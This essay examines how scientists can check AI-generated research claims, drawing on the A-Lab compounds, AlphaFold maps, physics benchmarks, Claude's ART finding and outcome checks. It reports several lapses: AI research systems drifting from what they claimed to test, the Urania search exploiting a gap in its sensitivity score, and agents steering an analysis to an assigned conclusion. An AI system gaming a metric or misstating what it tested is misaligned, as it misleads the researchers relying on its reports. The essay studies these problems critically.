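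An AI system may also test something other than what it proposed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, found a case in which a system proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it instead. The replacement's score is weak evidence about the addition. They call such mismatches claim drift, and looked for them in the work of three AI research systems on three computing tasks. Of 344 checks of whether a claim matched its source, code or experiment, they confirmed a mismatch in 14 and could not decide in 172 from the evidence available within the audit's fixed budget. With so many undecided cases, the low number of confirmed mismatches is not very reassuring. The team's own system did much better, with 3 mismatches and 26 undecided cases in 362 checks, though the same team had designed the audit.

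### The A-Lab's new compounds

The best-known dispute over an autonomous laboratory concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 that it had attempted. The process had four steps:

1. Researchers used calculations of energy to pick compounds that should be stable but that nobody seemed to have made.
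2. Software trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and moved the product to an X-ray machine.
4. Software worked out from the X-ray pattern which crystals the product contained. If the target made up too little of the product, another program could choose a new recipe.

An X-ray pattern is a row of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Chemists usually identify a powder by comparing its pattern with the measured patterns of known compounds. The A-Lab's targets had no measured patterns, so the team calculated patterns from the predicted structures and used them to train the software. A second program then adjusted a calculated pattern to fit the powder's measured pattern as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

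The predicted structure therefore served both as the A-Lab's target and as the reference its software used to check whether a synthesis had succeeded. If the software wrongly identified the target in a sample, the A-Lab would also stop searching for a better recipe.

In 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists published a critique of the A-Lab's work in *PRX Energy*. They examined each product, counting 43 instead of 41, and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that some of the calculated patterns fitted the data badly and that some of the compounds were already known.

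Their most interesting objection concerned disorder. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. The disordered crystal is a different material from the predicted one, and chemists may have known it for decades. The two can have very similar X-ray patterns, because the ordered version may add only a few weak peaks. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

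The assumption that the compounds were ordered affected several steps. The calculations left out disorder because modeling it takes a lot of computation. The A-Lab then looked for ordered compounds and compared its products with the patterns of ordered compounds. The test was not completely circular, because the software could detect that a target was missing, and did so for 17 of the 58. But it could not identify a disordered version of the target unless someone had included that option.

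Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a human could analyse the patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did make and measure dozens of products with little help. But it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new, which depended on the analysis of those patterns.

The critics' figure also has limits, because they reinterpreted the A-Lab's X-ray data and relied partly on what chemists expect of similar metals when they judged that a product was "probably" disordered. Neutron diffraction could independently check many of these cases. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei and can distinguish some metals that are neighbours in the periodic table and almost indistinguishable with X-rays.

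Autonomous experiments have since spread through chemistry, biology and materials science, but King says most AI systems for science still automate a single task, and the main difficulty is combining them. In some recent projects, people outside the AI system have made the decisive measurement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed small proteins to bind chosen targets, and that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them. The firms could measure whether a protein bound its target without accepting Claude's reasons for the design.

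Claude has also analysed laboratory measurements. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude a contract laboratory's raw data on a chemical compound. Claude put the compound's purity at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. The close match is good evidence that Claude analysed the data correctly, but both figures came from the same files, so any fault in the sample or the instrument would affect both.

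### AlphaFold and the map meant to check it

Crystallographers deal with a similar problem when they study proteins. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. To check the prediction, crystallographers scatter X-rays from a crystal of the protein, calculate a map of its electrons, and see whether the predicted atoms fit the map. But they often use the prediction itself to calculate the map.

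In simplified form, the density of electrons at a point **x** is

*ρ*(**x**) = (1/*V*) Σ |*F*(**h**)| cos(2π**h**·**x** − *φ*(**h**))

The sum has one wave for each scattered ray **h**, and *V* is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit. The brightness of each ray gives the size of its wave, |*F*|. Adding the waves also requires each wave's phase *φ*, which fixes where its peaks fall, but the detector does not record phases.

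One solution, called molecular replacement, is to take a model of a similar protein, find how it fits into the crystal, and calculate the phases it would produce. Crystallographers then combine these phases with the measured sizes of the waves. When no such model is available, they can now use an AlphaFold prediction instead.

The phases strongly affect the map. If the prediction puts a loop of the protein in the wrong place, the phases calculated from it can produce faint density there, which a crystallographer may take as confirmation. Crystallographers call this model bias, and they had to deal with it long before AlphaFold.

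They have several ways to detect it:

- They remove the parts of the prediction to which AlphaFold gives low confidence before they calculate any phases.
- They delete a doubtful loop, adjust the remaining atoms and make a new map. If the loop is really there, density should reappear in its place. The map is called an omit map.
- They map the difference between the measured waves and those calculated from the model. Atoms in the wrong place tend to leave a hole, and missing atoms tend to leave a peak.
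- They set aside some of the measured rays, often 5 or 10 per cent, and never use them to adjust the model.

For the last check, they calculate how badly the model predicts the rays they set aside:

*R*-free = Σ ||*F*(measured)| − |*F*(calculated)|| / Σ |*F*(measured)|

A model that fits the rays used in refinement much better than the rays held out has probably been adjusted to fit noise. *R*-free is good at exposing this general problem, but a single misplaced loop in a large protein may hardly change its value. An omit map is better for finding that kind of local error.

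Crystallographers can also get information about the phases without the prediction, from the way heavy atoms in the crystal, such as selenium, scatter X-rays. A map made from these phases does not depend on AlphaFold, so it is an independent check.

In *Nature Methods*, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues examined how far crystallographers can trust AlphaFold's predictions. They compared the predictions with 102 maps that they had made without using the published structures. The average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. Many predictions matched closely, but some with very high confidence scores were distorted or had parts in the wrong place. They advised treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses.

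The same researchers have also built a procedure that uses an AlphaFold prediction to make a map, rebuilds the model to fit the map, and gives the rebuilt model back to AlphaFold to guide its next prediction. They tried it on 215 recently published structures, and in 87 per cent of cases at least half of the positions along the protein's backbone came within two ångströms (about the width of two hydrogen atoms) of the published ones. The loop works because the measured rays stay the same in every round and can conflict with the prediction. Crystallographers also know where bias comes from and have spent decades developing ways to look for it, whereas the A-Lab's software was analysing patterns of compounds that nobody had measured before.

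### Generated data as evidence

AI can affect a test more directly by producing some of the data. In August 2026, news reports warned that generative AI could invent biological discoveries. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) identifies the source as an opinion article in the journal *Patterns* by Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University. Burger considers ten possible uses of generative AI in research on genes, proteins and other molecules. He explains how errors could arise but doesn't show how often they do.

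Burger mainly distinguishes between AI outputs that somebody will test and those that researchers use as evidence. If an AI system suggests a drug that doesn't work, researchers lose time and money, but the experiment will show the mistake. If the system fills gaps in the experiment's results, any mistakes it makes become part of the evidence.

For example, suppose researchers measure a protein in ten treated and ten untreated samples, but five of the treated measurements fail. The real average is 10 units in both groups. The researchers ask an AI system to fill in the missing values, and because earlier papers claimed that the treatment raises the protein, it supplies values that average 12. The treated group now averages 11, and the treatment seems to raise the protein. The difference comes entirely from the earlier papers, whose claim the experiment was supposed to test. This is inferential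 circularity, and a statistical test that treats all 20 values as measurements won't detect it.

The researchers in this example at least know which values the AI system supplied. Burger is more worried about software that changes real measurements between the raw signal and the final result. It might strengthen one signal and weaken another without producing anything that looks invented. Researchers would have trouble noticing this unless they understood the software very well. The error could also hide a real effect, so a treatment that works might appear to do nothing.

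AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein system, can produce what its developers called hallucinated structures in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. It usually marks these parts as low confidence, which can warn the user. A table of filled-in measurements has no such warning unless somebody adds one, so researchers should at least keep the raw signals and label every generated value. They can then repeat the analysis without the generated values and see whether the effect remains.

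### When the answer key is wrong

AI systems produce errors in tests, but they also expose errors in the tests that people set for them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and compared their final answers with those of the specialists who had supplied the problems and solutions. Most answers were numbers that would be hard to guess.

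The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have missed several more problems than it actually had. The team looked more closely, consulted the specialists, and found subtle errors in the original solutions. The specialists' corrections showed that Astra had been right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

The answer key served as an instrument in this test, and its reliability was as much in doubt as Astra's. A mismatch showed only that one of them was wrong. The team could resolve a mismatch because a calculation in physics can be retraced line by line, so the specialists could see for themselves where their own work was mistaken. Weber and his critics could not check a claimed detection of a gravitational wave in this way.

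But only a mismatch gives people a reason to look again, which may also be why published physical constants tend to cluster. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct. Unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same complicated number, so the main danger is a shared source of error, such as a wrong formula in a published paper. Some of the specialists had also used AI tools on their problems. Chandra and colleagues mention this because the solutions might have leaked to AI companies, but it also means that the answer key and the agents might share faults.

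The one problem that Astra failed required a different kind of judgement. Astra had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the person who set the problem knew how they had made the curve. Chandra and colleagues accept that the solution plays on the wording of the question. No agent solved it, but because of that wordplay, their failure is weaker evidence of a gap in their physics than a failed calculation would be.

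Faulty answer keys are common in other physics tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine answers that had been marked wrong on six widely used tests. On three of the tests, 148 of the 152 answers had been marked wrong because of a fault in the question, the key or the marking program. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent expression √6*P*/18.

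Scores rose a great deal after the corrections, but the size of the rise should be interpreted cautiously. On one set of physics questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent, but the first figure is for 202 questions and the second is for only the 116 that remained after the physicists removed flawed ones. In four of the six tests, the physicists also checked only questions on which all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer that was marked right because it matched a wrong key.

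Ansari and other physicists could not see the official solutions to a test called CritPt, so they worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 per cent on 56 of the test's questions, with the wording unchanged, when marked against these solutions. Its published score was 32.3 per cent on a set of 70 questions. The physicists attribute most of this gap to differences in marking, which seems likely given their other findings. Still, nobody can tell exactly where the two sets of solutions disagree without seeing the official ones.

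### The repeating DNA that Claude found

People can usually agree on what a correct answer to a physics problem would be. They have found this harder with a biological pattern that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the pattern to CRISPR, a system of repeated DNA in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

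Anthropic used about 950 Claude agents to search a huge database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The search took about 21 hours. One report covered a family of enzymes found in large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA, in units of about 200 letters. Anthropic named the system ART.

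*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, makes one claim about biology and one about AI. The biological claim is that a combination of reverse transcriptase, partner gene and tandem repeats exists. The AI claim is that language models can detect such anomalies on their own. Many of the biologists who criticized the paper objected to the AI claim, or to the word "discovery", rather than to the biological claim.

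The evidence for the repeats is good, and anyone with the sequence can look for them without trusting Claude, much as anyone can read the water level in Priestley's tube. Human scientists found in the laboratory that the virus copies the row into separate short pieces of RNA when it infects a *Staphylococcus* bacterium. This suggests that the repeats have a function but doesn't show what it is. Nobody has shown that ART edits genes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the paper's statement that the researchers have not shown the enzyme to be active.

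Biologists disagree about how important the finding is. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called it "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, however, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. On this view, the discovery comes when somebody works out what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota similarly noted that the results do not show the mechanism.

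CRISPR's history gives some support to both sides. Anthropic points out that scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, so an unexplained pattern can be an important beginning. But most unexplained patterns do not lead to a new technology, and the resemblance to CRISPR is only in the layout. To show that it goes further, biologists would have to find out what the RNA pieces do, for example by disabling the enzyme or removing the repeats and seeing what changes in the virus.

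How much of the work Claude did is also disputed. Anthropic said that its scientists only wrote the first prompt and did the laboratory work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Bot Mutiny reports that the paper describes two phases, in which the agents first searched without human help and the human authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Because Claude helped both to propose the finding and to analyse the evidence for it, others have reason to repeat the analysis with their own programs.

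### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had already known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a *New York Times* article, he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had used Claude to write code and draft papers, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models.

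Anthropic denies this. The company says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team cannot see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and, according to Recul, says he cannot prove it did. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. No public evidence settles the matter, because his drafts are unpublished and outsiders cannot inspect Claude's training data.

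The dispute matters to the biological claim mainly because it affects who gets credit. If Mestre's team found the same repeats by a separate route, it is even more certain that the repeats exist. The dispute matters much more to the claim about AI, because Yoon and colleagues make the auxiliary assumption that Claude noticed the repeats in the sequences in front of it and had not learned about them beforehand. Mestre's complaint challenges that assumption.

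The researchers have some evidence for their assumption. Records of the sessions show Claude examining the DNA and remarking on the repeats. The researchers also report signals inside Claude Mythos 5, the model they used, that respond to repeated DNA. These findings show that Claude can recognise repeats, so we needn't suppose that it remembered these particular ones. Its training may still have affected which enzymes it found interesting. Researchers could test the ability directly by planting repeats in artificial sequences that no one has published or discussed with Claude, as LIGO's leaders hid false signals in their detectors. Success would show that Claude can find such patterns without having heard of them, though not how it found ART.

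### Who decides which experiments are possible

People had also narrowed the question before the agents began searching for ART. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, and other scientists had built the database that the agents searched. Within those limits, the agents had more freedom than ordinary software. A standard program sorts DNA by features listed in advance, so it misses unusual features that aren't on the list. Claude picked out the repeats although nobody had told it to look for them.

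Laboratory systems usually have less freedom. King defines a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses, runs and analyses experiments "within a defined experimental domain". People set that domain by deciding which ingredients the robots can reach, which instruments they can use and which number to increase. Predictive models work within similar limits, since people choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

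An AI system may choose experiments very well and still miss the one that matters. Suppose an AI system had run the neutral-current detector with its original muon trigger, and could change the beam energy but not the trigger. It could have run a very efficient series of experiments without recording a single neutral current. The A-Lab was similarly limited. It could try another recipe when the software reported a failure, but it could examine the product only with X-rays, and it could not decide that a sample needed neutrons.

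Chandra and colleagues see a related weakness in AI agents that work on theory. In their experience, agents are not good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues stress that they cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have different ones. What researchers find interesting also depends on their training, so an agent with unfamiliar taste might sometimes be right.

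According to King, nobody has yet solved the problem of how a machine could invent concepts that its designers did not give it. If a machine did this and then designed an instrument to measure them, its results would be harder to judge than anything the A-Lab produced. Leeman and colleagues could criticise the A-Lab because chemists already understood X-ray patterns and knew many of the compounds. With a new concept and a new instrument, critics would have no known examples to compare with the readings, and might have to ask the AI system that proposed the claim how to calibrate the instrument.

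## When do outcome checks of AI-generated science escape the circle?

People who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning may still be able to check its predictions. For example, someone can test a new glue by sticking a hook to a wall and hanging a weight on it, without learning the AI system's theory of glue. This is an outcome check, which judges a claim by whether a stated result occurs and ignores the reasoning behind the claim. Weber's critics also looked for a stated result, but they and Weber could not agree on whether their detectors could detect it. The glue test avoids this problem because everyone already knows how to tell whether a hook has fallen.

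### Four conditions

An outcome check can support a claim without first assuming it if four conditions hold:

- People can describe the outcome in terms they trusted before anyone made the claim.
- The reading does not pass through the theory or AI model under test.
- The outcome would probably be different if the claim were false.
- Plausible rival explanations predict a different outcome.

No single author has proposed this list. It is a synthesis, and its parts come from different places.

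The need for trusted terms comes from Norton's idea of "winding back" a measurement to a description that neither side disputes. Judges who share such a description can also first test the instrument on examples with known answers. Trusted terms can still be mistaken, as De Luc found with the boiling point of water, but people can check for such mistakes without first deciding whether the new claim is true.

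Kosso's demand for an independent instrument theory and Doboszewski and Elder's account of inferential circularity both support keeping the reading separate from the claim being tested. This separation is a matter of degree. The ATLAS physicists used a disputed assumption in their measurement, but it could hardly have changed the result. It is therefore useful to ask how far the theory or model could have shifted the reading towards the answer it predicts.

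The requirement that a false claim would probably fail the check restates Doboszewski and Elder's first question, and Mayo's error statistics has the same aim. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, trace this requirement to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must face tests that could prove it wrong. They also support the condition about rivals, because they ask for new experiments that distinguish between competing explanations.

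A test that a false claim would probably fail rules out most rivals, but one can survive it, so rivals need separate mention. Suppose an AI system claims that a drug shrinks tumours by blocking a certain enzyme. A biologist gives this a probability of 0.01, and gives 0.02 to the rival idea that the drug harms all dividing cells. Nothing else would make the tumours shrink. If the enzyme claim is false, they shrink only about 2 per cent of the time, so this is a demanding test. Yet if they do shrink, the rival is still twice as likely as the enzyme claim.

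The conditions concern success. When the predicted outcome fails to appear, Duhem's problem remains.

### From arithmetic to gravitational-wave detectors

The conditions fit some AI-generated claims much better than others:

| Claim | Trusted terms? | Reading independent of the claim? | Would a false claim probably fail? | Do rivals predict something else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,051 equals 83 × 97 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
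| A new detector design is more sensitive than LIGO's planned one | Yes | Yes | Mostly, in simulation | Partly |
| A drug reduces scarring in liver cells | Yes | Yes | Depends on the controls | Depends on the controls |
| Four learned numbers fully describe a swinging double pendulum | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

The factored number is the easiest case because checking it requires no observation of the world. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, whereas 83 and 91 would have given 7,553. The check works whether the AI system used a clever method or guessed. But it confirms only the factors, so if the system also claims that its method works quickly on much larger numbers, someone has to test that separately.

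Detector designs are harder to judge. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program called Urania to look for better versions of LIGO. It searched a simulated grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers with hundreds of adjustable settings, which can represent both familiar detectors and ones no physicist has drawn. Urania started from thousands of mostly random combinations of settings, improved the promising ones and removed parts that made no difference. An existing physics simulator, Finesse, calculated how sensitive each design would be.

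After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present detectors. Krenn and colleagues made the comparison fairer by first optimising Voyager's settings for each kind of signal. For waves from the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it might record about 69 times as many of these events.

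Physicists can accept these scores without knowing why a design works, because Finesse uses the ordinary physics of light and mirrors, which does not depend on Urania. But Urania's designs could exploit weaknesses in the scoring. When Krenn and colleagues calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs with narrow sensitivity peaks at those frequencies. These designs scored well but would have been poor detectors. The team therefore used 100 frequencies. A stronger check would score the finished designs at frequencies that Urania had never used, much as crystallographers set aside some of their X-ray data.

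The main score also left out heat. Krenn and colleagues calculated that noise from heat in the mirror coatings was unacceptably high in the designs with short cavities between very light mirrors, so they raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. Even so, the design for a broad range of signals would need better coatings to reach its full advantage at low frequencies. They built none of the detectors, and they list mirror control and tolerance of lost light among the things that still need study. Their simulations are good evidence that the designs beat Voyager under the simulator's physics, but much weaker evidence that a finished detector would.

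Krenn and colleagues could partly explain how the designs work. In one meant to detect supernovae, light pushes on mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. The researchers made the simulated mirrors infinitely heavy, so that the light could no longer move them, and compared the two versions. They found that the movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little noise. Testing this explanation required a different comparison from the one that had shown the design was sensitive.

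### Drugs tested on cells

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a laboratory test of drugs for liver fibrosis (scarring). Gary Peltz of Stanford University drew on the literature and decades of experience to choose two existing drugs that might treat it. Co-Scientist, an AI system built on Google's Gemini models, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

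Biologists could recognise scarring long before Co-Scientist existed, and they did not need Co-Scientist to measure it. The test could also contradict a prediction, as it did for Peltz's choices. But how strongly it supports the two successful drugs depends on details missing from Google DeepMind's account, including the size of the effects, the number of samples and the controls.

Untreated control cells from the same donor would show how much scarring occurs without treatment. Control cells treated with a drug already known to reduce scarring would act as a surrogate signal, showing that the test can detect a benefit. Without these controls, Peltz's two failures are ambiguous in the same way as the null result from Tyson's bar. The two successes suggest that the test was working, but only to someone who already believes they are real.

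The story is weaker evidence that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than Peltz does. If exactly two of the five drugs work and someone divides the five at random into a list of three and a list of two, both working drugs will land on the longer list three times in ten. A fair comparison would need many more drugs and lists of equal length.

Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs* (2026), a set of presentation slides, reports a similar success with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Co-Scientist proposed new uses for approved drugs, expert oncologists selected some of the proposals, and laboratory tests on cells supported them. The slides give no effect sizes either, and the oncologists deserve part of the credit for the choice of drugs. The result also needs a comparison with healthy cells, since many poisons kill leukaemia cells in a dish. If a drug harms both kinds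 of cell equally, general toxicity would explain the result just as well.

### Variables that match no human concept

The case is harder when the AI system also supplies the concepts. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on videos of nine moving systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. They wanted to find state variables, the smallest set of numbers that fully describes a system at a given moment. For a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, physicists normally use four: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing.

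The method's first network compresses two video frames, each made of 49,152 numbers, and predicts the next two frames. A geometric calculation then estimates how many independent numbers the compressed version contains. A second network reduces it to that many numbers, which become the learned state variables.

The estimate for the double pendulum was 4.7, according to a Columbia Engineering press release (2022). Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and speeds come in pairs. This gave the right answer, four, but it relied on a fact from mechanics, and the method was supposed to need no knowledge of physics. The rounding is reasonable for a pendulum but harder to justify for the fire, where the answer was 24 and nobody knows the true number.

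Two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The other two matched nothing the researchers tried, including speeds, energies and various combinations. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones. The paper is a little more encouraging than the press release, because it shows that the variables did contain information about the familiar quantities, but mixed together. Chen and colleagues trained another small network to work out those quantities from all four variables, and it recovered each arm's angle to within about 10 degrees.

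Chen and colleagues checked variables that they could not interpret by looking at the video predicted with them. They found that comparing predicted and real frames pixel by pixel can mislead, because a prediction that had faded to an empty background sometimes scored better than a clear picture with the arms slightly out of place. They therefore tested whether ordinary image software could still find the arms in the predicted frames. This check uses trusted terms and does not rely on the learned variables. The long predictions made with those variables did best on it.

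No such software could pick out the relevant quantities in a fire. For systems like this, Chen and colleagues measured how far the predicted video departed from what a network trained on the learned variables would predict. This measure therefore depends on the model under test. They defended it by showing that it closely tracked the ordinary check on pendulums. That is a kind of calibration, and Collins's doubt about surrogates applies, because a fire may differ from a pendulum in ways that matter.

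Even a perfect prediction would not show that these are the right variables, because different runs produce different sets that predict about equally well. Chen and colleagues accept this and point out that physicists also have a choice of variables, since they can describe a pendulum by its energies instead of its angle and speed. The claim that four numbers are enough is therefore easier to check than any claim that these four have a special place in nature.

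Later researchers have tried to make learned variables easier to use. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) requires the variables to change smoothly over time, so that scientists can study the rules they follow. *LyTimeT* (2025) uses correlation to select the variables that seem most physically meaningful. This should make them easier to interpret, but if "meaningful" means similar to quantities that people already know, the method will tend to discard new concepts. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that some video models spread the direction of motion over dozens of dimensions instead of storing motion in a few compact variables.

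### The right answer for the wrong reason

A claim can pass an outcome check even though the explanation that came with it is wrong. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It learned to predict where planets would go, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, but it predicted the force elsewhere poorly. When they searched for an equation that fitted those predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

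Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this so badly that a circular orbit became a blurred cloud inside the network. Liu and colleagues supplied continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

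Liu and colleagues also varied how much of a planet's past the network could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and extended the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the last few positions, it computed something like Newton's gravitational force. So the failure Vafa and colleagues found is not a fixed limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues' result strengthens the more general point, because an ellipse and a force law can both predict the same orbit.

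Someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month may not care which method the network uses. But if another star passed close by, a network that continues ellipses would go wrong, while one that calculates forces could in principle be extended to include the new star. To test the explanation, a judge has to find a situation like this, where rival explanations predict different results.

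Medicine has similar tests. If an AI system claims that a drug reduces scarring by blocking a particular protein, biologists can remove the protein from some cells and test the drug on those cells. If the drug works just as well without the protein, it may still be a good treatment, but the explanation is wrong.

A wrong explanation does most harm when people use it to decide where else a result will hold. Vafa and colleagues found that models whose guesses better fitted the true structure of a problem also did better on new tasks that depended on that structure. Liver cells in a dish cannot show whether a drug will reach a patient's liver at a safe dose, or what it will do to other organs. A correct account of how the drug works would help biologists predict some of this, but they would still have to test their predictions.

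### Slow tests and long queues

Checks as good as multiplication are rare outside mathematics and computing. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts fields where a computer can verify a candidate almost at once with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, according to James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford whose view Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

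One result is that more hypotheses are waiting to be tested. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 637 scientists. About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection, and about 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

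These are scientists' own impressions, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. The survey therefore cannot show how many good ideas are waiting, or how serious a loss the backlog represents.

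Scientists with many claims to test will be tempted to use easier checks, such as a simulation or a second AI system's opinion. These can help them decide what to test first, but they are a poor substitute for the experiment because they are more likely to share assumptions with the system that made the claim, as the A-Lab's software did.

Outcome checks are also less reliable when there are many candidates, because someone can keep testing until one passes. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 drugs, none of which works, and the laboratory test wrongly passes 5 per cent of useless drugs. About five will seem to work, and the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. If the laboratory reports only its best result, readers will see what looks like a successful prediction. Retesting every apparent success on fresh samples would cut the expected number of false successes from five per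 project to about one in every four projects.

This problem arises only when the check can make mistakes. An AI system may try a billion wrong factors of a number before it finds the right one, and multiplication will still prove that the answer is correct. But when the check has a gap, a powerful search is likely to find it, as happened with Urania's narrow peaks. Judges therefore need to know how many candidates the system tried and how often the check passes something that doesn't work.

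### Adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak think AI systems should spend more of their effort trying to refute claims. A software agent can run its program, see it fail and try again. An agent that only analyses existing data gets no such feedback from the world, and can keep changing the analysis until a pattern appears. Fa and Culjak argue that AI has made analysis so easy that researchers no longer have a good excuse for leaving out checks that might have refuted their claims. They want every result to come with the best attempt to refute it.

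In a demonstration of the danger, two AI agents analyzed the same American health survey. One was told to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no link. Both could choose which people to include and which other factors to adjust for, as long as the choices were defensible, and each reached its assigned conclusion.

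| Agent's task | Change in depression score for 10 extra units of vitamin D | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. The second agent's interval is wide enough to include the first agent's estimate, so the second agent had too little evidence to detect a small link and did not show that there is none. Still, someone who read only the first conclusion would get a very different impression from someone who read only the second.

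The experiment also shows a weakness in their proposal. The second agent was in effect an adversary, and it could make a result disappear by choosing a less precise analysis. Adversaries can also succeed by luck. If 20 independent attacks on a true claim each have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. An attack is good evidence only if the attacker fixed the analysis in advance and that analysis could have detected the claimed effect.

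Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, deal with the problem of luck in a system called POPPER. One AI agent proposes a test of some consequence of a hypothesis, having seen only the column names and descriptions of the available data. A second agent runs the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. POPPER converts each p-value *p* into a score:

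*e* = *κp*^(*κ* − 1)

where *κ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the scores from successive tests. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however many tests the agents decide to run.

In one example, POPPER tested the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates production of an immune protein. The first test found no evidence for it (*p* = 1) and scored 0.5. The second (*p* = 0.0088) scored about 5.3, which brought the product of the scores to 2.67. A later test (*p* = 0.00047) raised the product to about 31, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

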